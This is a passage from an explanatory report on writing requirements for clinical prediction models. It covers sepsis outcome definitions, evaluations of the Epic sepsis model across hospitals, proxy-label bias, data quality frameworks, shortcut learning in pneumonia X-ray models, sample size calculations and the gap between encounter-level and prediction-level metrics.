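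The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity as the alert threshold changes, and the area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. The model has its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3 but its highest AUROC on SEP-1. Dutta and colleagues summarise performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the measures that depend on PPV and, by a small margin, of calibration (how closely predicted risk matches observed risk), but not of AUROC.

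Part of the reversal comes from the number of cases. Scoring patients at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 under any definition, but an AUPRC equal to the share of visits that the definition counts as sepsis. The model's AUPRC is about 8 times that baseline for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for ASE, which puts SEP-1 first again. ASE ranks last by AUROC, AUPRC and this ratio, so its low rank on these measures is more robust than the order of the other two.

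A model trained on Sepsis-3 can still rank patients better under SEP-1. One plausible reason is that SEP-1 onset depends on abnormal vital signs and failing organs, which the model can read from the record, whereas Sepsis-3 onset depends on a clinician's decision to test or treat.

### What a hospital commits itself to

If a contract required an AUROC of at least 0.90 for sepsis, this model would pass under the SEP-1 definition and fail under the other two. A supplier and a hospital could then disagree in good faith about whether the product met the contract.

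A requirement for early warning depends just as heavily on the definition of sepsis. Under ASE, half the patients with sepsis reach onset within 1.7 hours of arrival, so no system in the hospital could meet the requirement "The system shall alert staff at least three hours before onset" for them. A team that chose ASE would have to write a different requirement for patients who are already very ill when they arrive.

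The choice of definition also affects which patients the system should flag. Of the 135,163 people who visited the emergency department and were not admitted, 374 had sepsis according to Sepsis-3, 44 according to SEP-1 and 6 according to ASE. If a hospital chooses Sepsis-3, its system is meant to flag several hundred people whom its doctors did not admit. Doctors may have missed a dangerous illness in some of them, others may have had an infection that antibiotics could treat at home, and a few may have been transferred to another hospital. The hospital would need to review their records to decide whether it wants alerts for them.

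Sepsis-3 seems the most defensible starting point for an alert meant to prompt early examination, since a missed case is usually worse than an unnecessary check. A hospital whose managers care most about the federal quality measure has a reason to prefer SEP-1, although the version Dutta and colleagues computed from records differs from the official measure. ASE suits a hospital that wants to compare its sepsis rates from year to year. Because each definition is a database query, a team can train a model on one and report results for all three with little extra work.

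The specification should contain the query and its version number. Officials are already considering an updated version of ASE, and a hospital that records only the name could see its results change for no clinical reason. The team also has to check that the query finds the right patients. Dutta and colleagues checked theirs against 35 randomly chosen records, which should catch gross errors but is a small sample for results on nearly 200,000 visits.

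### The same model in different parts of the hospital

The choice of patients can change the results as much as the choice of definition. The model's AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to the mix of patients. An emergency department sees people with sprained ankles as well as people close to death, and a model can easily rank the second group as higher risk. In intensive care almost everyone has abnormal vital signs, so those signs are less useful for ranking patients.

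The same effect inflates the overall AUROC of 0.89. In about 68% of visits, the emergency department did not admit the patient, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among the 43,247 visits that led to admission, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. A hospital that wants help with patients sick enough to be admitted should expect performance closer to 0.75.

Different groups also need different thresholds. Across all visits, a score of 9 out of 100 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It flagged 21.2% of visits and caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, which gave a PPV of 19.5% and a sensitivity of 69.4%. The hospital cannot write a threshold of 18 for these patients into its requirements, because nobody knows on arrival who will be admitted.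 However, it can set separate thresholds for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care, because the record shows where each patient is.

The point in the workflow at which the system makes its prediction also matters. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and an alert that arrives afterwards may give them no new information. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only predictions made before particular orders. With predictions from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the results for Sepsis-3 and ASE did not get worse, and the AUROC for SEP-1 fell slightly. But with predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

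The paper concludes that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That fits the results for cultures and antibiotics but is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.75. The rise in AUPRC does not resolve this conflict, because it might only mean that sepsis was more common among the patients left in the analysis. Still, the new version does much better than the old one. When an earlier study by Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions from before treatment, the old version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A hospital that wants early warnings should write the cut-off into its requirement, for example by counting an alert as a success only if it comes before the first lactate, culture or antibiotic order.

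All these results come from one hospital group over less than six months, and performance also varies between health systems. The differences between definitions and between units are still large enough that a hospital elsewhere should measure both before it sets a target.

### When the record stands in for the condition

Sepsis-3 and ASE both depend on what clinicians did. If nobody suspected an infection, took a culture or gave antibiotics, the patient does not count as having had sepsis, even if they did have it. A model trained on either definition therefore learns to predict a proxy for sepsis rather than the disease itself.

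*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example of the harm this can do. It examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care programmes. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted those costs well, and race was not among its inputs.

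The researchers compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the level that triggered automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care, so a model that predicted cost accurately underestimated their needs. If the software had ranked equally sick patients equally, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

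Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the requirement itself was wrong. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and in the manufacturer's national data the new target reduced this excess by 84%. That is a large improvement for a one-line change to the specification, but it partly follows from the method, since the new target included health and the researchers measured success by counting illnesses. The number of recorded chronic conditions is also only a proxy for health, because someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record than someone equally ill who goes often.

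A sepsis team can look for the same problem before it trains anything. It can describe in clinical terms which patients it wants to find, compare that description with the database rule, and identify who would fit one but not the other. Patients with unrecognised sepsis are the greatest concern, because the rule labels them as not having sepsis and any alert about them counts as a false alarm. During a silent evaluation, clinicians could review a sample of patients who had high scores but no cultures or antibiotics. If many of them had sepsis, the hospital should change the outcome definition before it adjusts the model.

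## What has to be specified about the data?

Data quality is the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use, according to *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records*. Data requirements therefore depend on the operating context and the outcome definition. A team needs separate requirements for the training data, the test data and the live data the system receives.

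### Training, test and live data

Developers fit a model to the training data and hold back the test data to measure how well it works on new patients. A requirement that suits one set can do harm in the other. Because sepsis is rare, developers sometimes train on equal numbers of patients with and without it, so that the model has enough cases to learn from, and then correct the predicted risks. If they also tested on equal numbers, the hypothetical alert that had a PPV of 30% on a realistic mix of patients would appear to have a PPV of 89%.

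Test data must also be independent of the training data. If X-rays of the same patient appear in both sets, the model may score well by recognising the patient. A tester can rule this out by comparing patient identifiers, if the dataset has them.

A sepsis team might start from requirements like these:

| | Training data | Test data | Live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient groups | Include every unit where the alert will run | Include enough patients with sepsis in each group that needs its own figure | Show no score for patients outside the intended use |
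| Provenance | Record the source, dates and every modification | Come from a later period or a different hospital | Record which device or interface supplied each value |
| Labels | Use the same outcome query at every site | Have two clinicians review a random sample | Store later diagnoses so that staff can check past alerts |
| Missing values | Report the share missing by variable, unit and patient group | Keep the gaps that occur in practice | Warn staff when a data feed stops |
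| Time stamps | Use only values that staff could see at the time of the prediction | Apply the same rule | Deliver laboratory results within a set number of minutes |
| Measurement | Record the device and method | Report performance for each device | Compare a new device with the old one before using its readings |

### Labels, gaps and time stamps

People who label records or images often disagree. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a standard procedure, more than one expert rater where possible, and an agreed way to reach consensus. A requirement on agreement shouldn't rely on the raw percentage, because two raters who consider most patients healthy will often agree by chance. Suppose two clinicians review the same 100 records and each finds ten cases of sepsis, seven of them the same. They agree on 94 records, but if each had picked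 ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, which here is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The team should keep both sets of labels as well as the consensus, since the disagreements show which patients are hard to classify.

Missing values can carry information. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an empty cholesterol field, which may mean that the doctor saw no reason to order the test. A lactate result missing from a sepsis model's input could mean much the same. But a broken laboratory interface produces the same blank, and the model would then assess a very ill patient as if the doctor had not been worried. The live data therefore need a code that distinguishes "not ordered" from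 "not received". Gaps can also differ between groups. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who cannot afford to travel to appointments may have less complete records.

A blood result has separate time stamps for when the nurse took the sample, when the laboratory finished the analysis and when the result appeared on the ward. If developers use the sampling time, the model learns from results that staff did not yet have, and it appears to give earlier warnings than it would in practice. A tester can check for this by replaying old records in the order they reached the ward and comparing the scores.

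A dataset can include many patients from a group and still measure them inaccurately. Alderman and colleagues note that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, read too high in people with darker skin. A sepsis model that uses these readings could underestimate how ill such patients are, even if the training data included plenty of them. Training data can also be too clean. Schwabe and colleagues advise developers to compare the noise in the training data with the noise they expect in use, because a model trained only on careful measurements may fail on hurried ones.

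### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on something that happens to accompany a disease in the training data rather than on the disease itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana.

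A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The main reason was the difference in how common pneumonia was at each site. The labels marked it on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

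A separate model correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but the model could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image.

This alone does not prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers tested it with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is convincing evidence that the model used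 the hospital as a shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

A simple data requirement would have exposed the problem: "For each hospital, department and type of scanner, the team shall report the share of images with pneumonia and the model's AUROC." Before training a model, the team would have seen that 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH. After testing it, they would have seen that the AUROC was 0.931 for the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Knowing the hospital doesn't help the model predict pneumonia when all the images come from the same one.

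The labels differed too. Software assigned them from radiologists' written reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted an image as positive if the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Labelling therefore explains some of the gap between the hospitals, and requiring one labelling rule at every site would have revealed this.

A system for a single hospital can have the same fault. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the type of scanner was another possible shortcut.

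Testing at another hospital is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't catch every shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut may exist at both sites. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that detects portable scanners will look accurate everywhere. Researchers have proposed more direct checks. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suggest training separate models to check a dataset for shortcuts such as differences in contrast and sharpness. *RoentMod* describes a tool that makes altered versions of real X-rays. These images can reveal a model's shortcuts, and adding them to the training data can reduce its reliance on those shortcuts.

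The problem persists in newer and much larger pathology foundation models, which learn from huge collections of tissue images and are then adapted to particular tasks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that De Jong and colleagues could predict which medical centre an image came from with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten models they examined. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found no model that was robust on every sample. A model may not rely on information about the centre, but it could use it as a shortcut whenever a disease is more common at some centres than at others.

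*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which researchers digitised the same slides on several scanners. The predicted risks shifted even though the AUROC stayed much the same, and such a shift could move a patient across a treatment threshold with no change in the tissue. A hospital can run the same test by scanning a set of slides on its old and new machines and requiring that the predicted risk for nearly every slide stay on the same side of the threshold.

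### How many patients a promise needs

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a sepsis alert's sensitivity to within 0.05, and expects it to be about 0.60. Only patients who have sepsis count towards sensitivity. If there are *n* of them and the true sensitivity is *p*, the measured value will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the truth about 95% of the time. Setting that margin equal to *d* and solving for *n* gives:

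n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 369

If 4.1% of hospital encounters involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 9,000 encounters (369 / 0.041) to find 369 cases. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of its patients and has the same rate of sepsis, it needs about 180,000 encounters (9,000 / 0.05).

A hospital that tests on 9,000 encounters will have about 18 patients with sepsis from that group. The margin of error for sensitivity is then about 0.23, so a measured sensitivity of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.37 to 0.83. Such a test is too small to support a supplier's promise that the alert "works equally well for all groups". Even the 198,494 visits in the test by Dutta and colleagues would include only about 290 Sepsis-3 cases from a 5% group, for a margin of nearly 0.06. Under the SEP-1 definition, there would be about 118 cases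 and a margin of 0.09.

The hospital can write the requirement with a margin of 0.10, which needs only a quarter as many patients, or about 45,000 encounters for the group. It can pool data with other hospitals if they measure and label in the same way. It can also search older records for patients from the group who had sepsis, because sensitivity does not depend on the number of patients without sepsis in the sample. But PPV does depend on that number, and treatment may have changed since then. If none of this is feasible, the requirement should be to report the group's sensitivity with its margin and to update it as cases accumulate.

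The formula covers one measure and treats every encounter as independent, but the same patient may return several times, which reduces the information in the sample. Riley notes in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing a model on new data are too small to give reliable answers, and recommends calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of using rules of thumb. The calculation should also cover calibration and any other measure that matters.

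Training data need a different sample size calculation from test data. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* reports both sizes for a model that predicts hospital visits for falls and fractures among older people. Developing the model with up to 90 predictor parameters required at least 50,927 people, but testing it in a new population required only 10,882, including 523 who had a fall or fracture. The training size rises with the number of parameters the model has to learn. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains that the test size does not depend on the model's complexity, because the model is already fixed. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* cautions that training datasets of the recommended size can still yield very uncertain predictions.

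### METRIC, STANDING Together and the goal model

A team can start from the METRIC framework by Schwabe and colleagues, which draws on 120 publications to list 15 aspects of medical training data. The aspects are grouped into five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. Each aspect has a definition, and most have an example. The framework covers whether a dataset suits a known purpose, but leaves out security, privacy and documentation. It has no guidelines for measuring the aspects, so a team still has to turn each one into a testable requirement.

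STANDING Together, the set of recommendations Alderman and colleagues describe, focuses more on what the people who create and use datasets should disclose. It has 18 recommendations on documenting a dataset and 11 on using one. Creators should state details including where the data came from, which groups are missing, how many values are unknown and how measurement may differ between groups. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The online voting was lenient, since an item was removed only if three quarters of the voters wanted to exclude it, and none was. A meeting of 26 people then applied a stricter test, dropped three items and added one. The recommendations are good evidence of what experts consider worth disclosing, but not that disclosure leads to safer systems.

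Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, go further and try to score how suitable a dataset is. Their Data Requirement Goal Model is a diagram that splits the aim of having suitable data into goals for quantity, quality, management and ethics, and then into smaller goals and tasks. Users follow flowcharts to decide how much each goal matters for their project, then rate a dataset against the goals. The diagram combines the ratings into a total from 0 to 100. The researchers propose a pass mark of 70 but give no evidence for it.

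They tried the method on two completed projects. One had aimed to diagnose anaemia from videos of fingertips, sorting people into four classes from severely anaemic to healthy. The plan for 100 participants looked promising when scored. But the project recruited only 80, with too few men, people with fair skin and people with moderate or severe anaemia. Even after the team removed some healthy participants, the classes were in a ratio of 3:5:12:40. The dataset scored poorly, which matched the project's outcome. The model missed many cases and did badly on fair skin, and the project stopped.

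This is weak evidence that the method works, because the researchers already knew the outcomes when they scored the data. The size targets are also doubtful. For tabular data, the method requires at least ten records per class or ten per input variable, whichever is larger. This rule comes largely from practitioners' experience. Yamani and colleagues set the anaemia project's minimum at 40, based on its four classes. But the device recorded three colour values under each of four lights. If the model used all 12 values as inputs, the rule would require 120 participants, and the original plan would not have met it.

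The pneumonia case is a useful test of all three. METRIC includes checks on whether distributions are stable across relevant subsets and whether classes are reasonably balanced within each one, which would have led a careful team to compare the two hospitals. STANDING Together recommends that creators explain how they combined data from several sources and whether acquisition differed between groups, so it would probably have revealed the scanners and the labelling rule. The goal model has no goal that links the site to the outcome. The combined collection would easily have met its target of 10,000 images per class for image models built from scratch, with 15,868 pneumonia images and far more without pneumonia. METRIC seems the best prompt for a team writing its own requirements, and STANDING Together the best basis for questions to a supplier. The goal model could help a team compare candidate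 datasets, but the team should not use its total to decide whether a dataset is good enough.

### What developers report

Goerss and colleagues advise vendors to state the size, gender distribution and ethnicity of their training data and to describe the final test data. Public documents on approved products seldom contain this much detail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 4.5% reported participants' demographic characteristics, and 53.3% omitted the sample size. The median reported sample size was 300, which is fewer than the 369 cases in the sensitivity example even if every participant had the condition.

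Reporting has improved somewhat. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that sex was reported for 43.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had assessed bias for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5% of those cleared before.

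*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of 20 radiology products approved in Japan. For the test of the software on its own, none of the inserts included all three of age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases. One product that marks lung nodules was tested on 36 cases with 28 abnormal images, so its reported sensitivity of 78.4% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

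These audits measure what manufacturers publish, and a company may hold much better records than its public summary suggests. According to *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias*, for instance, the Act requires the technical documentation that assessors review to describe the datasets. But a hospital that has only the public summary cannot tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one, so it should ask for the missing details in the contract.

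Dataset creators do little better. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared five standard formats for describing datasets with the STANDING Together recommendations. The closest match, a questionnaire called Healthsheet, covered 29 of the 51 items they derived from the recommendations, and 13 items appeared in none of the formats. They found 260 completed documents, of which 18 described health datasets. Their search ended in September 2024, three months before Alderman and colleagues published the recommendations, so it cannot show whether practice has changed since. The work involved is one likely obstacle. Filling in a Healthsheet for Heinke and colleagues' own diabetes dataset took more than 15 people over two months.

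### Revising the requirements in rounds

A data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg that specifying data requirements is useless. This is a serious objection, because often nobody knows which data a model needs until someone has tried to build it. Yamani and colleagues concede that the same problem affects quantity, since the better methods for estimating how much training data a project needs require an initial dataset and a working model.

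In their second example, researchers forecasting sunlight for solar farms in Saudi Arabia tried different amounts of data and found that two years were enough for one city but not for another, Najran, because several months were missing and rainfall had been unusual. "At least two years of data" was therefore the wrong requirement. A better one would also have limited the gaps and specified typical weather, but the researchers discovered this only after a failed attempt. A hospital whose two years of records include a pandemic could have the same problem.

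Teams should treat early data requirements as provisional. Yamani and colleagues describe a method by Ishikawa and Matsuno in which every goal starts with the status "feasibility unknown", and experiments then confirm or rule out its feasibility. A sepsis team could begin with a year of records, train a simple model and examine its errors by unit and patient group. If the model misses many sepsis cases on the surgical wards, the team might next require data from more surgical patients or better time stamps for operations. The team also has to revisit the requirements after launch, because patients and clinical practice change over time.

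The team can still settle many data requirements before training the first model. It needs no experiment to know that training and test patients must not overlap, that a prediction must not use results obtained after the time of prediction, or that it must record which scanner took each image. Some omissions cannot be corrected later. For example, a hospital that never stored the scanner type may be unable to recover it.

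Revising test data is riskier than revising training data. If a team removes difficult patients from the test data after seeing a poor result, the measured performance improves even though the system hasn't changed. The team should therefore set the rules for the final test before looking at any results, and reserve data for it from patients whose data nobody has used to choose between models. If the team later finds a real fault in the test data, such as a mislabelled ward, it can correct the fault and report the results with and without the correction.

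## How good is good enough, and by which measure?

After setting aside its test data, a team has to decide what result would count as a pass. "The model shall be accurate" is not an adequate criterion, because accuracy can fall when a model's predictions improve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among the 894 women in a test, 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX had predicted, so the researchers corrected its probabilities. At the usual threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, the corrected model caught more of the cancers but also flagged more benign tumours. Its accuracy dropped markedly, because accuracy gives equal weight to an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer.

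Van Calster and colleagues compare 32 measures and in most cases recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition. They treat sensitivity and PPV as optional, but a hospital buying an alert needs these too, because they determine how many patients staff will have to check.

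### One model at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, which Dutta and colleagues also studied. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. The test covered 227,091 encounters (hospital visits, including those only to the emergency department) at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. For each system, the researchers measured specificity and PPV at the threshold where the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, before onset.

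| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic | One academic | Six academic and community | One safety-net |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

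Hospitals rank differently depending on the measure. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but its PPV is lower than Oregon's because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Thresholds differ even more across hospitals. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would flag well under 60% of its patients with sepsis.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before the patient reaches hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found a lower AUROC in intensive care than in the emergency department, which fits this explanation, but four sites are too few to rule out other causes.

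Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity from 7% to 14%. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the hospitals had tuned only version 2 and only its alerts reached staff. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic under Sepsis-3, which turns a false alarm into a correct one. This effect is probably small, because version 1 had also been triggering alerts before the switch, and sepsis rates did not change after it.

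Epic's own figures for version 1 were too optimistic. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 11 sites, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. For version 2 Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the results from the four health systems fall both above and below that range. Epic's newer range looks like a fair estimate, but a hospital still can't use it to predict how well the model will perform on its own wards.

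Wong and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the deadline moved up to the clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients the model flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. In Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but about a quarter of the alerts gave no advance warning. This analysis cannot show whether the model finds patients whom doctors would miss altogether, because Sepsis-3 includes only patients whom doctors eventually treated.

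### The patients missing from the headline figure

The 60% figure leaves out many patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available, because scores without one varied too much when Epic tested the model. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, since they had no valid score. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

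The exclusion is reasonable in a study of the algorithm, which cannot flag a patient it has not scored. But the hospital is responsible for those patients too. If Michigan counts them as missed, the system flags 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or 42% of all patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues discuss the exclusion in the paper, but a manager who read only the abstract would see the AUROC and not learn about the exclusion.

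A hospital can prevent this misunderstanding with a counting rule: "Every encounter that meets the outcome definition shall count towards sensitivity, whether or not the system produced a score." The hospital also needs to specify how staff will screen patients without a score until the blood count arrives.

### What 60% sensitivity means in Michigan

Out of every 1,000 Michigan encounters that remained in the study, 41 involved sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the model flags about 25 of these (60%) and misses about 16. It also flags 17% of the other 959, which adds about 163 false alarms. About 188 encounters are therefore flagged in total, and 13% of them involve sepsis, which is the model's positive predictive value (PPV).

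Michigan's encounters averaged about 272 a day over four months, so the model would flag roughly 51 patients a day, of whom about seven would have sepsis. Nurses can more easily judge whether they could check 51 patients a day than whether an AUROC of 0.82 is good enough. However, the count of 51 includes each patient only once, even if their score crosses the threshold many times.

### One patient, 48 scores

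Epic's model produces a score every 15 minutes. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 and develops sepsis at 20:00. The model produces 48 scores before onset, of which four exceed the threshold between 9:00 and 10:00 and eight exceed it between 18:00 and 20:00.

*Encounter-level* evaluation scores the model once per visit. The model raised at least one alert before onset, so this visit is a true positive. *Prediction-level* evaluation scores every prediction and requires a time horizon, the period within which sepsis must follow for an alert to count as correct. With a four-hour horizon, all 16 scores from 16:00 onwards should be above the threshold. Only eight are, so sensitivity for this patient is 50%, and the four morning alerts count as false positives.

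With the four-hour horizon, Wong and colleagues found that sensitivity fell from 60% to between 25% and 44%. PPV was between 2% and 4%, so staff would have to check 24 alerts at Emory and 69 at Michigan for each correct one. When the horizon was the whole hospital stay, they would have to check only four to eight, because an alert three days before onset then counts as correct. The longer horizon lowered AUROC, however. At Emory, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, while PPV rose from 4% to 14%.

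Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods directly. They ran a silent evaluation of the same Epic model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, PPV was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction, so the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from about six to 24.

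Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays lasted a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

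The bias can also go the other way. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) applied a different model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, where the records of patients without sepsis tended to be longer than the pre-onset records of patients with it. A longer record offers more chances for a high score. If each hourly score had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a five-hour record would have a 5% chance of at least one and a 48-hour record a 38% chance. Shortening the records of patients without sepsis to match the others raised the per-patient AUROC by 0.08. A hospital therefore can't correct a supplier's per-patient figure by subtracting a fixed amount.

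Prediction-level results also depend on the method. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour horizon, far above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found with the same horizon. Local tuning may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so a model could not score higher just by predicting more risk soon after arrival, when sepsis usually starts. The 0.62 result is good evidence that the unit of analysis matters, but it is a poor estimate of performance at other hospitals.

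Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left PPV low. With the same rule, the per-prediction AUROC in the Boston study fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues explain that early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. The scoring may also account for part of the fall, if it counted a patient flagged three hours earlier as unflagged.

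Do and colleagues measure the burden in alarms per patient-hour. At 80% sensitivity, their model raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or 0.14 if it was silenced for four hours after each alarm. In a 20-bed unit where nobody had sepsis, that would be 11 false alarms an hour, or about three with the silencing.

The unit in a requirement should depend on what staff do with the output. If a nurse is expected to examine the patient as soon as an alert fires, the hospital needs the PPV per alert, after muting, over a horizon of a few hours. If the system adds patients to a watch list that a team reviews once a day, encounter-level figures better reflect the team's work.

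### Are 25 early detections worth 163 false alarms?

*Net benefit* combines the two kinds of error in one figure, using a judgement about how bad each one is. The people who will respond to the alerts have to choose a threshold probability, *p*, which is the lowest risk of sepsis at which they would want to examine a patient. A doctor who sets *p* at 10% accepts nine unnecessary examinations for each useful one. For that doctor, the harm of a false alarm is one ninth of the benefit of a correct alert.

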